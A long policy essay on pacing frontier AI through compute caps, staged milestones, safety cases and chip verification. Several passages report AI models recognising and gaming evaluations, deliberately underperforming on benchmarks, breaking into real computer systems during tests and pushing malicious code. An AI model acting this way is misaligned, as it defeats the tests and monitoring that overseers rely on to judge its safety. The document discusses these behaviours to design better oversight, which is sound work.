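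Forecasters outside the AI Futures Project doubt that governments and companies will slow AI down by that much. Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that a panel from the Swift Centre saw a 19% chance that deliberate pacing of any kind would delay by a year or more the arrival of AI that beats top experts.

### Relabelling research

An obvious way for companies to cheat on a cap is to call capability research something else. A team could describe an experiment as safety work, or generate training data while appearing to serve customers. Leicht thinks that input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they are also fairly easy to game.

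Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition that deliberately errs on the strict side, sometimes counting harmless work as capability research. It would ignore jobs that use very little computing power. They point out that a broader definition covering everything an AI company does would be impossible to evade, but it would give the company no incentive to move chips to safety research or to customers.

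Lifland and colleagues suggested another approach in August. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for research whose code and results it publishes, with limited exceptions. Auditors would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety. The company could use the 25% to work on capabilities, but its competitors would get the results for free.

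Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but they estimate in a supplement that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all a company's computing power, one with a 15% cap could hide enough to do 40% more research than the rule allows. A tight cap therefore needs more accurate auditing than a loose one.

Enforcing a waiting period requires tracking computing power, even though the rule never mentions it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could run the forbidden model on chips that nobody is watching. Auditors therefore have to account for all the chips before they can say that none is being used to break the rule.

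SB 27 would also let research move to other companies. A start-up below the $1 billion limit could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the work would not count towards the developer's cap. The developer might then obtain the results through a purchase or a partnership. Extending the wait to customers who do AI research would close this route, but developers would then have to find out what their customers were doing.

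### Whose interests the rules serve

Many people distrust a call for restraint from the head of a leading AI company. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. After an earlier Anthropic call for a pause, Scientific American reported that sceptics saw such announcements as a business strategy. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November 30 announcement, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

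The company's lobbying gives more specific grounds for suspicion. A draft federal bill from Anthropic leaked, and on December 7 Amodei conceded that its clause overriding state laws was too broad, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Such a clause could have cancelled a law like SB 27. Amodei now says that federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying them should not protect companies from lawsuits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points, though he considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

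Asking who would gain from each rule is more useful than asking about its proposer's motives, since a self-interested person can still propose a good rule. A cap on the share of computing power used for research favours whichever company owns the most chips, since 15% of a larger total is larger. It also costs every company less than it appears to, because chips taken out of research can earn money from customers. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has already suggested Meta might shift computing power to serving customers. A waiting period probably hurts the leading company most, since it has the most to gain from a new model that nobody else has.

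Karpf's best argument is about enforcement. Amodei compares outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, but an evaluator invited by the company, unlike a bank supervisor, cannot call on serious government penalties. This is a reason to put the rules into law, which Amodei also wants. It is also a good reason to give little weight to the voluntary 14 days, which Anthropic can drop whenever it likes.

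### If China does not slow down

Parrack argues that the United States can go slower because its real advantage over China is its chips, which give it about nine times as much computing power, and not its research lead of a few months. It could match China's research with a small part of that computing power and use the rest for AI workers and defence. If China had 1 unit of computing power and the United States had 9, and each spent 0.5 on research, the United States would have 8.5 left for everything else and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

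Going slower might also delay progress less than it seems to. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. A lead is worth little if Chinese spies can steal it overnight, so time spent on security might protect more of the lead than racing would.

The American margin looks smaller for individual companies. By Parrack's figures, a leading American developer has only about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. If the Chinese company used 66% of its computing power for capability research, like Larsen and Dean's imaginary company, an American rival under a 20% cap would have slightly more research computing (3.5 × 20% = 70% of the Chinese company's total), but under a 15% cap it would have about a fifth less. So the cap that gains a year might also remove the American advantage in research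 while the cap is in force.

That would not put China ahead immediately. The American company would start with better models, and Chinese developers who learn from those models would have less to copy. But it makes a strict cap hard to sustain for much more than a year without either tighter export controls or an agreement.

### From a national rule to an international one

Larsen and Dean, Lifland, and Amodei all treat domestic rules as a step towards an agreement with China, and Lifland thinks an American pause would also show China that the United States is serious. Some supporters of pacing doubt that starting nationally would help much. Shengjia Zhao, one of 1,386 signers now listed on the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wrote there that pacing "works only if it is done internationally", and that a bad version could make things worse.

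American experience would help with part of the task. Officials would learn how to define capability research and where companies cheat, and they could offer China a rule that already binds American companies. Experience with auditing would help less, because China would have little reason to trust an American auditor's reading of an American company's logs, and each side would want evidence that did not expose its secrets. Fist and colleagues say the technology for producing such evidence is immature and that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world are working on it.

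The cap would also be difficult to negotiate. If both countries limited research to 20% of their computing power, the United States would still have nine times as much research computing as China. Chinese negotiators would probably demand equal amounts, which would require the United States to give up much more. A 60-day waiting period avoids this dispute because it is the same length for both countries. But to enforce it, inspectors would have to know which model each laboratory was using for which task, which is much harder to observe from outside than the number of chips in a building.

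## Setting milestones and deciding when the next stage may begin

The milestones for starting the next stage can concern what AI systems can do, what people know about the systems' safety, or whether institutions and monitoring are ready. A regime needs all three kinds, because a country can meet one and still fail the others. For example, its inspectors might be able to track every chip in a data centre even though nobody understands the models running there.

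| Kind of milestone | Example | What would count as meeting it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | No permitted model can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there | Testers remove the model's safeguards, train it further for the task, and it still fails by a wide margin | Outside evaluators or a government institute, with full access to the model |
| What people know about its safety | Testers can catch a model that hides bad goals | They pick out nearly all the models that another team has secretly trained to misbehave | The team that trained those models |
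| Whether institutions and monitoring are ready | Inspectors can account for nearly all advanced chips | Chipmakers' sales records match what inspectors find in data centres | Inspectors from a rival country |

Readiness is the easiest to judge, because inspectors can hold a drill. One government hides some chips or pretends to start a forbidden training run, and the inspectors have to detect it.

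Bengio and colleagues recommend large safety margins for capability thresholds, because tests can miss a dangerous ability. If the worry is a model that can take over a company's whole network, the regulator might set the threshold at one that can take over a single well-defended server. Better tests would allow smaller margins.

Safety is the hardest milestone, because the regulator needs to know what a model would do in situations that nobody can stage. One approach is to check the testers by giving them a mix of ordinary models and secretly corrupted ones. If the regulator wants 95% confidence that testers catch at least nine in ten corrupted models, they would have to catch 29 out of 29, because testers who catch only 90% would still catch 29 in a row about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If they missed one, they would need to catch 45 out of 46. They would also have to clear most of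 the ordinary models, since otherwise they could pass by calling every model corrupted.

Even a perfect score shows only that testers can find the kinds of deception that people know how to plant. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes similar use of the company's experience with deliberately adversarial training. From that experience alone, it concludes only that severe hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

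### How tests stop working

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test on which people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A rule forbidding models to score above 50% would have looked very permissive in March, but Astra would have broken it eight months later.

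The two November scores cause another problem, because under an 80% limit the same model would have been legal on one setup and illegal on the other. A regulator should probably count the best score anyone can get, because a thief or a determined customer will also look for the best setup.

A milestone lasts longer if the law names an ability and lets technical staff replace or combine the tests that measure it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI has saturated many benchmarks in recent years and recommends "benchmark stitching" as a sounder basis for extrapolation. This method uses results from models that have taken more than one test to compare the tests' difficulty and put them on a single scale. Harder tests can then extend the scale when models master the existing ones.

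A combined scale is still imprecise, like any other measure of general ability. METR's "time horizon" rates an AI by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. In January, one of the measure's main creators wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision, and that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. At that rate they double every three and a half months, so if a measurement could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the regulator could be wrong by three and a half months about when a model crossed the threshold.

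Models can also recognise tests. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues warned that advanced AI might behave differently under evaluation. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that this awareness might have weakened the alignment test results. By October, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic disagreed about why newer models had behaved better in one of the institute's evaluations, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either better training or recognition of the test could explain the improvement.

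That disagreement matters for a gate. If a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. A company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day could then have up to 1,000 incidents a day. If the model also recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 300 would count as evidence, and the true rate in real use could be as high as one in 100.

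Testers can reduce this problem by studying records of real work, where a model has less reason to think it is being tested. They can't eliminate it, so a regulator shouldn't treat good behaviour in tests as sufficient evidence for letting the next stage begin.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case should connect test results to a conclusion about safety. Bengio and colleagues want developers to identify the hazards, describe the protections, model what could happen and make claims that evidence could prove false. Companies already write similar documents for aircraft, medical devices and defence software. The government would set the acceptable level of risk, hire experts to examine the argument, run its own tests, and hold the developer liable if its claims turned out to be wrong.

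Anthropic's August report comes fairly close. Its section on misalignment argues from eight numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards would probably stop most kinds of harm. The section also lists ways the argument could fail, such as sudden changes as models grow, or models being more aware of tests than the company believes. In one part of the report, Claude, the model family being assessed, reviews the assessment. This may catch some errors, but a regulator couldn't count it as an outside check.

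The third claim is that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects everything it does and that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this claim with experience of earlier models, the work on adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the new models, and its alignment tests. Each of these alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

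Several weak pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of four checks would miss a misaligned model 30% of the time. All four would miss it about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴) if they fail independently, but 30% of the time if the model can fool them all in the same way. An examiner should therefore spend much of the review looking for a shared weakness. An obvious candidate is that the model can tell when it is being tested.

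Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying safety cases. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Even when a model does well on alignment benchmarks, outsiders can't easily tell whether it was merely trained to do well on them. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and finding ways to test them.

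This is a good reason to expect less from the first gate. In the first stage, the regulator could require developers to publish detailed evidence and let outsiders try to reproduce it, before anyone sets a passing score. Dropping safety cases altogether would be a mistake, because they make developers write down a specific argument that critics can challenge.

### From evidence to a decision

A gate decision could run like this:

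1. **Before the stage begins**, the regulator publishes the milestones and the general methods of testing, but keeps some test questions secret.
2. **The developer submits its safety case**, along with the raw results, its failed tests and a history of how it trained its models.
3. **Outside teams test the models.** Bengio and colleagues would give auditors on-site access, a view of the model's internal workings and permission to train it further, from the start of development. A separate team tries to refute the safety case.
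4. **The regulator decides and gives reasons.** It marks each milestone as met, not met or undetermined, and publishes any dissenting opinions.
5. **The regulator keeps the power to reverse the decision.** It names in advance the incidents or test results that would bring back the old ceiling.

A regulator can order a company to stop running a model on monitored chips, but it can't recall a model that anyone has been able to download. So the first models above an old ceiling should stay in monitored data centres until the regulator is fairly sure it won't want to reverse its decision to raise the ceiling.

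*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between countries over what is safe. In one scene, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. That would undermine every safety case, because testers study a model before its release. Chinese regulators think the work is fine and American regulators want to ban it, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree to a ban.

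The critique compares this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar gives a clear sign that missiles are coming. For dangerous AI, the sign would be a consensus among a panel of experts, who often disagree. One of the plan's creators replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better procedure, and thought that even case-by-case bargaining with full transparency would improve on the present. That may be true, but a country is more likely to sign if it knows what happens to the ceiling while the two sides argue.

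The most important choice is what to do when a milestone is marked "undetermined". The ceiling stays if the burden of proof is on the developer and rises if it is on the regulator. Bengio and colleagues put the burden on the developer, partly because companies know their own systems best and governments may not be able to build the necessary expertise quickly.

American drug law shows how much it can matter whether a stage begins by default or only with a regulator's approval. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960, a less stubborn reviewer might have let it through by doing nothing, but the FDA's Frances Kelsey delayed it by repeatedly asking for more data. By the time the company gave up in March 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to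 severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress changed the law that year to require the FDA's approval before any new drug could go on sale.

There are reasonable arguments against putting the burden of proof on the developer. No developer can prove that a model will never do harm, so a strict enough regulator could refuse approval forever. Large companies can also afford longer safety cases than small ones, and whoever writes the case chooses what to emphasize. Modern drug rules avoid some of these problems by not requiring approval at every stage. A company can begin a small first trial in people 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects, but it needs approval to sell the drug. An AI regulator could similarly let small improvements go ahead unless it objected, and put the burden of proof on the developer for each new ceiling. It would have to track the combined effect of the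 small improvements, or a company could reach the next ceiling without asking for approval.

### How company thresholds have worked

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, contained something like a gate. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the protections each required, and that the company committed to pause development if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that pledge with more flexible responses. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

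Anthropic lists further versions dated April 2, April 29 and May 26, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, making five versions in less than five months. Between one risk report and the next, the company revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision is sensible when tests go out of date this quickly. But Anthropic was revising thresholds it had to meet itself. Under a legal gate, someone other than the developer should have the power to revise them.

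The threshold for automated research has received the most thorough outside scrutiny. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of later evidence from elsewhere. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with imprecise questions, and counted one missing answer as a "no".

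Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was the company's threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

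Five days later, on November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold covers expected as well as observed speed-ups. A forecast is a good reason for a regulator to halt development early, but a poor reason to let the next stage begin. The public answer went from "not yet" to "yes" in about three months, so a regulator that reviewed thresholds once a year could easily have missed the change.

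METR's other main review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), concerned misalignment and was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models had limited abilities, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

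That finding would do little to help a regulator decide whether the next stage may begin. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't very capable, its safety is not a reason to allow a more capable one. The regulator should ask which parts of the safety case would still hold for the more capable models the next stage would allow.

Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so anyone relying on the public report alone would have been too reassured. The problem was greater in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other developers go faster. This is a real concern for people who want AI to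 slow down, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that rival companies can copy what works, independent scientists can form their own views, and everyone can see which evaluators are good. The people deciding whether the next stage may begin would need to see all the evidence, but the regulator could keep a secret annex for details that would speed up research. The regulator should choose what goes into the annex, because a company could use it to hide its weakest evidence.

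Outside review can also turn up problems that a company's own search overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which the company's models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The company discovered a fourth only after it began collecting transcripts for METR and realized that the search had missed some transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

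Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives. METR has repeatedly criticized Anthropic's evidence in published reviews, so it doesn't appear to be a captured evaluator. But Gyges is right about authority, since METR could not make Anthropic wait for better evidence even though it could show that the February evidence was inadequate.

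### Two precedents

American policy on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, is the closest historical example of rules that loosened as evidence came in. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to put off certain experiments, partly because bacteria carrying foreign genes might spread disease. Researchers met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to discuss safeguards. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that banned a few kinds of experiment, such as cloning the genes for powerful toxins, and sorted the rest into four levels of laboratory containment.

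Scientists then studied the danger directly. A workshop in 1977 concluded that the weakened bacterium used in most laboratories was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. In a maximum-containment laboratory, NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria infected mice far less readily than the virus itself did. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978 and several more times afterwards, exempting most experiments by the early 1980s, and the feared epidemic never happened. In October 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

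The NIH guidelines worked partly because the strictest laboratories could produce the evidence for relaxing them. An AI regime could copy this by letting a few secure sites study systems above the general ceiling, although supporters of a full halt would consider even that too dangerous. The guidelines were also easy to enforce among academics, because the NIH could withdraw their funding.

The comparison has several limits. An AI model may behave well in tests because it detects that it is being tested, which bacteria cannot do. A finding that a bacterial strain is harmless stays useful, whereas a finding about one AI model may not apply to its more capable successor. And because the evidence on recombinant DNA was nearly all reassuring, the precedent doesn't show whether scientists and companies would have accepted a ceiling that stayed low for decades because the results were bad.

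Drug trials are better evidence that a gate between stages can stop a project from advancing. In the United States, a first-phase trial usually involves 20 to 80 people, a second-phase trial up to several hundred, and a third-phase trial up to several thousand. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, an industry report, found that 52% of drugs in the first phase moved on, as did 29% in the second and 58% in the third, and that the FDA approved 91% of the drugs that companies submitted. Together, these rates mean that about 8% of the drugs that entered human trials reached the market.

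Running drug trials in phases limits the harm from most mistakes. In London in March 2006, six healthy volunteers took an experimental antibody called TGN1412, at a dose 500 times smaller than the one that had seemed safe in animals. All six suffered organ failure, though they survived. The safety margin failed because the drug affected human immune cells differently from those of monkeys, but the trial had exposed only six people.

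Regulators can't rely on a test of a dangerous AI staying as small as an early drug trial. A model that escapes from a test of six computers could affect people everywhere, and the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test environment. Developers also keep training their models, whereas a drug stays the same chemical throughout its trials, and an AI, unlike a drug, can help its maker develop the next one faster. An AI regulator can therefore learn from drug trials how to write down the conditions for success in advance, but can't conclude from them that starting small will be enough.

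### A worked example

Suppose the first stage makes companies wait before using new models for AI research, and the next stage shortens that wait. One milestone is that a developer's models must be improving less than twice as fast as Anthropic's did between March 2024 and October 2025. At a faster pace, testers might not have time to examine one model before the next arrived.

The measure is a combined score from many benchmarks. It has to include unreleased models, which the regulator dates from the day most employees could use them, as METR did. Otherwise a company could appear to be progressing more slowly by not releasing its best models. A staff survey would not be good enough. Brinsa reports that in informal polls at Anthropic, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But METR's main analysis found that the company's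 benchmark scores were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before.

The margin of error on that 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If other estimates had errors in the same proportion, the burden of proof would often decide the result:

| Estimate | Margin of error | If the developer must prove it is below 2 | If the regulator must prove it is above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.0–1.9 | Gate opens | Gate opens |
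| 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 | Gate stays shut | Gate opens |
| 2.6 | 2.1–3.8 | Gate stays shut | Gate stays shut |

If the developer bears the burden of proof, the next stage may begin only when the estimate is below about 1.36, whereas any estimate up to about 2.5 is enough if the regulator bears it. A developer whose true figure was 1.5 would probably be held back under the stricter rule, even though it had met the milestone.

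Four times as much independent evidence would roughly halve the margin, and a developer could then pass with an estimate of up to about 1.65. But some of the uncertainty comes from assumptions. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Collecting more scores of the same kind would not settle which assumption to use, so the regulator should choose the method before it sees the results.

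METR's own staff did not all agree about the speed-up, so the gate also needs a rule for disputed results. Two teams chosen by the regulator could analyse the same raw data separately. If both find that the speed-up's whole margin of error is below 2, the developer has met the milestone. If only one does, they publish the reason for the difference, and a third team has 60 days to run the test most likely to settle the dispute. The gate stays shut during that time and, if the teams still disagree, until the next review six months later, when the developer can bring new evidence. After the gate opens, an estimate of 2 or more at any later review would immediately bring back the longer wait, and the developer could appeal afterwards.

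Benchmarks mostly cover tasks with clear answers, so progress on open-ended research could be slower or faster than progress on the benchmarks. A company could also train a model to do slightly worse on them. The regulator would therefore need the other two kinds of milestone as well, and should not let a very good result on one make up for a failure on another.

### Opening too early and never opening

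A regulator that gives approval too early may not find out for years. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that the drug had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Doctors could stop prescribing Vioxx, but if an AI model above the ceiling has copied itself elsewhere or helped to design its successor, withdrawing approval may achieve very little.

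Small steps reduce this risk if the regulator waits long enough between them to see the effects of each one. The regulator should also be suspicious when a test result improves just after it becomes a milestone, because developers may have trained for the test.

When the next stage never begins, the reason is usually less dramatic. People blame regulators much more for accidents they allowed than for benefits they delayed, so asking for one more study always looks safe. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. By the end of 1992, the agency had rules for approving drugs for serious diseases on earlier evidence, with further trials to follow. Congress had also let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for target dates for completing reviews.

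An AI regulator could adopt the target dates. When it refuses to let a developer advance, it should state which milestone the developer failed, what evidence would change the decision and when the next review will be. The regulator should have to make a decision by the target date, but missing the date should not trigger automatic approval, as it would have for thalidomide under the 60-day rule. The regulator may also have to pay for the missing research, since a company that can earn money below the ceiling has limited reason to fund research that would also benefit its rivals.

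Some milestones may prove impossible to meet. If the rules require a mathematical proof that a model is safe, and ten years of research bring nobody closer to one, governments will have to choose between a weaker standard and a permanent ban. They should make that choice openly. A regulator that quietly lowers the standard to let a model pass gives up the main protection the milestone was supposed to provide.

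## Monitoring chips, data centres and research

To enforce a ceiling, a regulator has to know where the existing AI chips are, where new ones go, what people use them for and what researchers are discovering. Inspectors can count chips, so locating them is much easier than finding out what they are computing or what a researcher has just worked out.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation each one needs. A country can watch a rival from outside, using satellites, power data, customs and financial records, and informants. If the rival agrees, it can also send inspectors to data centres, chip factories and AI companies. Chips that report their own location or use need the chipmakers' help as well. No single method is foolproof, so Wasil and colleagues would combine several to make up for each one's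 weaknesses.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even very soon, if they had the political will. Most of the methods they studied still needed years of development, but they argued that inspectors with enough access could often substitute for the missing technology.

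### Finding the chips that already exist

MIRI's draft treaty would have intelligence agencies and police in member countries look for chips. They would, according to Scher and colleagues, use sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption, tips from insiders and challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites at another country's request.

Large data centres are easy to detect. Commercial satellites can make out objects less than a metre across, and infrared cameras can detect the heat that chips give off. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check, because companies' own publications don't fully show what they are building.

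Electricity use also roughly indicates how much computing a site does. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 300,000 of them need about 210 megawatts before cooling, as much as a medium-sized city. MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and these need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Investigators can't find groups that small from the air or from grid data, so they need records of who bought the chips.

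According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's designers estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these chips are in giant data centres, and investigators would trace the others through the customer records of chip designers like Nvidia and manufacturers like Taiwan's TSMC. Both countries would then move their chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could visit.

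The missing 1.5% would still be a lot of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI chips are equivalent to 20 million H100s. 1.5% of that is 300,000 H100s, or 18,750 times MIRI's limit of 16. At full speed, they could do 10²⁴ operations, the most that MIRI would allow in a training run, in just under an hour. ChinaTalk puts China's total at 1.8 to 4.8 million. If only China were hiding chips, 1.5% would be 27,000 to 72,000, and the same run would take four to ten hours.

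Plan A can tolerate a gap of this size because companies working in the open would have far more computing power than a covert project. In its scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research, while a covert project has about 500,000. With a two-hundredth of the research computing, the covert project would fall far behind. MIRI's treaty can tolerate less because it would stop companies working in the open from advancing, and a covert project could then train larger models than anyone else.

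The 98.5% is also a forecast, and it assumes that the American government does its part well. Plan A estimates with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the US clear proof. The remaining 1.5% is therefore close to the pessimistic case, but team members had different intuitions and say they remain very unsure.

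Experience with export controls is less encouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total computing power and 3.3% of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. That 3.3% is more than twice the share that Plan A expects to lose.

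The comparison is a little unfair to Plan A, because a deal would require China to declare its chips and admit inspectors, which it does not do today. But customer records do not show where smuggled chips end up. If the best outside estimates of China's total still range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, the United States could not tell whether a declaration of 3 million was complete. A large error in that total would be a much bigger problem than a missing 1.5%.

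### Iraq's hidden programme

Nuclear inspectors who look mainly at what a country declares can miss a secret weapons programme, as they did in Iraq. Before 1991, Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected its declared nuclear sites. The inspectors mostly checked that the declared material was still there, and it was. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and within months they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre they had been visiting for years.

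The agency then had to repair its system. In 1992 its board reaffirmed that inspectors could ask to see undeclared sites in special cases. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement under which countries report on much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the factories that make sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with only 24 hours' notice, and take samples that may reveal traces of secret work. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA also routinely uses satellite images to check countries' reports and plan inspections.

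The repair took six years, longer than Plan A would hold AI at the level of top experts. It is also incomplete, because each country chooses whether to accept the protocol. More than 140 have brought it into force, but Iran, which had applied it provisionally, stopped in 2021. Countries that have joined on easier terms have little reason to accept harder ones later, so an AI agreement should give inspectors access to undeclared sites from the first day, as MIRI's draft does through challenge inspections.

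AI inspectors would have a harder task than nuclear inspectors in one respect. Enriching uranium leaves particles that a cotton swab can pick up long afterwards, but a chip that has finished a forbidden training run looks the same as one that hasn't, so inspectors who arrive late may not be able to tell how it was used.

### Following new chips

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few factories can make them. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to a United Nations brief on verification (2025). Under Plan A, the United States and China would tell the few companies that design and make these chips to sell only to licensed customers, and both countries would post auditors at the factories.

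Tracking new chips also makes the chips already missing matter less. If the monitored stock doubled every year and nobody diverted any new chips, a hidden stock equal to 1.5% of the monitored stock would fall below 0.1% of it in four years. This helps a plan in which monitored companies stay ahead of any covert project. The hidden stock itself would not shrink, however, and it would become more useful as algorithms improved.

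After a chip leaves the factory, someone has to check that it stays where it should. Scher and Thiergart describe a simple way to do this and a sophisticated one. In the simple one, inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips and set up security cameras to make sure none leave. They could start immediately, but a government would have to let foreigners into some of its most valuable buildings.

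Alternatively, the chip can report its location by exchanging signals with servers in several known places. Signals take time to travel, so the delays show roughly where the chip is. Nobody has to enter the building, and the other country learns only the general area. But this works only if each chip can prove its identity, and Scher and Thiergart expected that chips would need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on the method.

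The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) suggested that the Commerce Department introduce location checks through ordinary export licences. Owners outside the United States would periodically have to prove that their chips were not in China. This would probably be worth doing even without a treaty, because officials would learn how many chips go missing and which sellers lost them. But it would not reassure China, because the United States would run the system and exempt its own chips.

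### Checking what the chips are doing

A data centre full of declared chips can serve customers, run weather models or train a forbidden AI, and these uses look much alike from outside. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power consumption alone would reveal forbidden training if a government were trying to disguise it.

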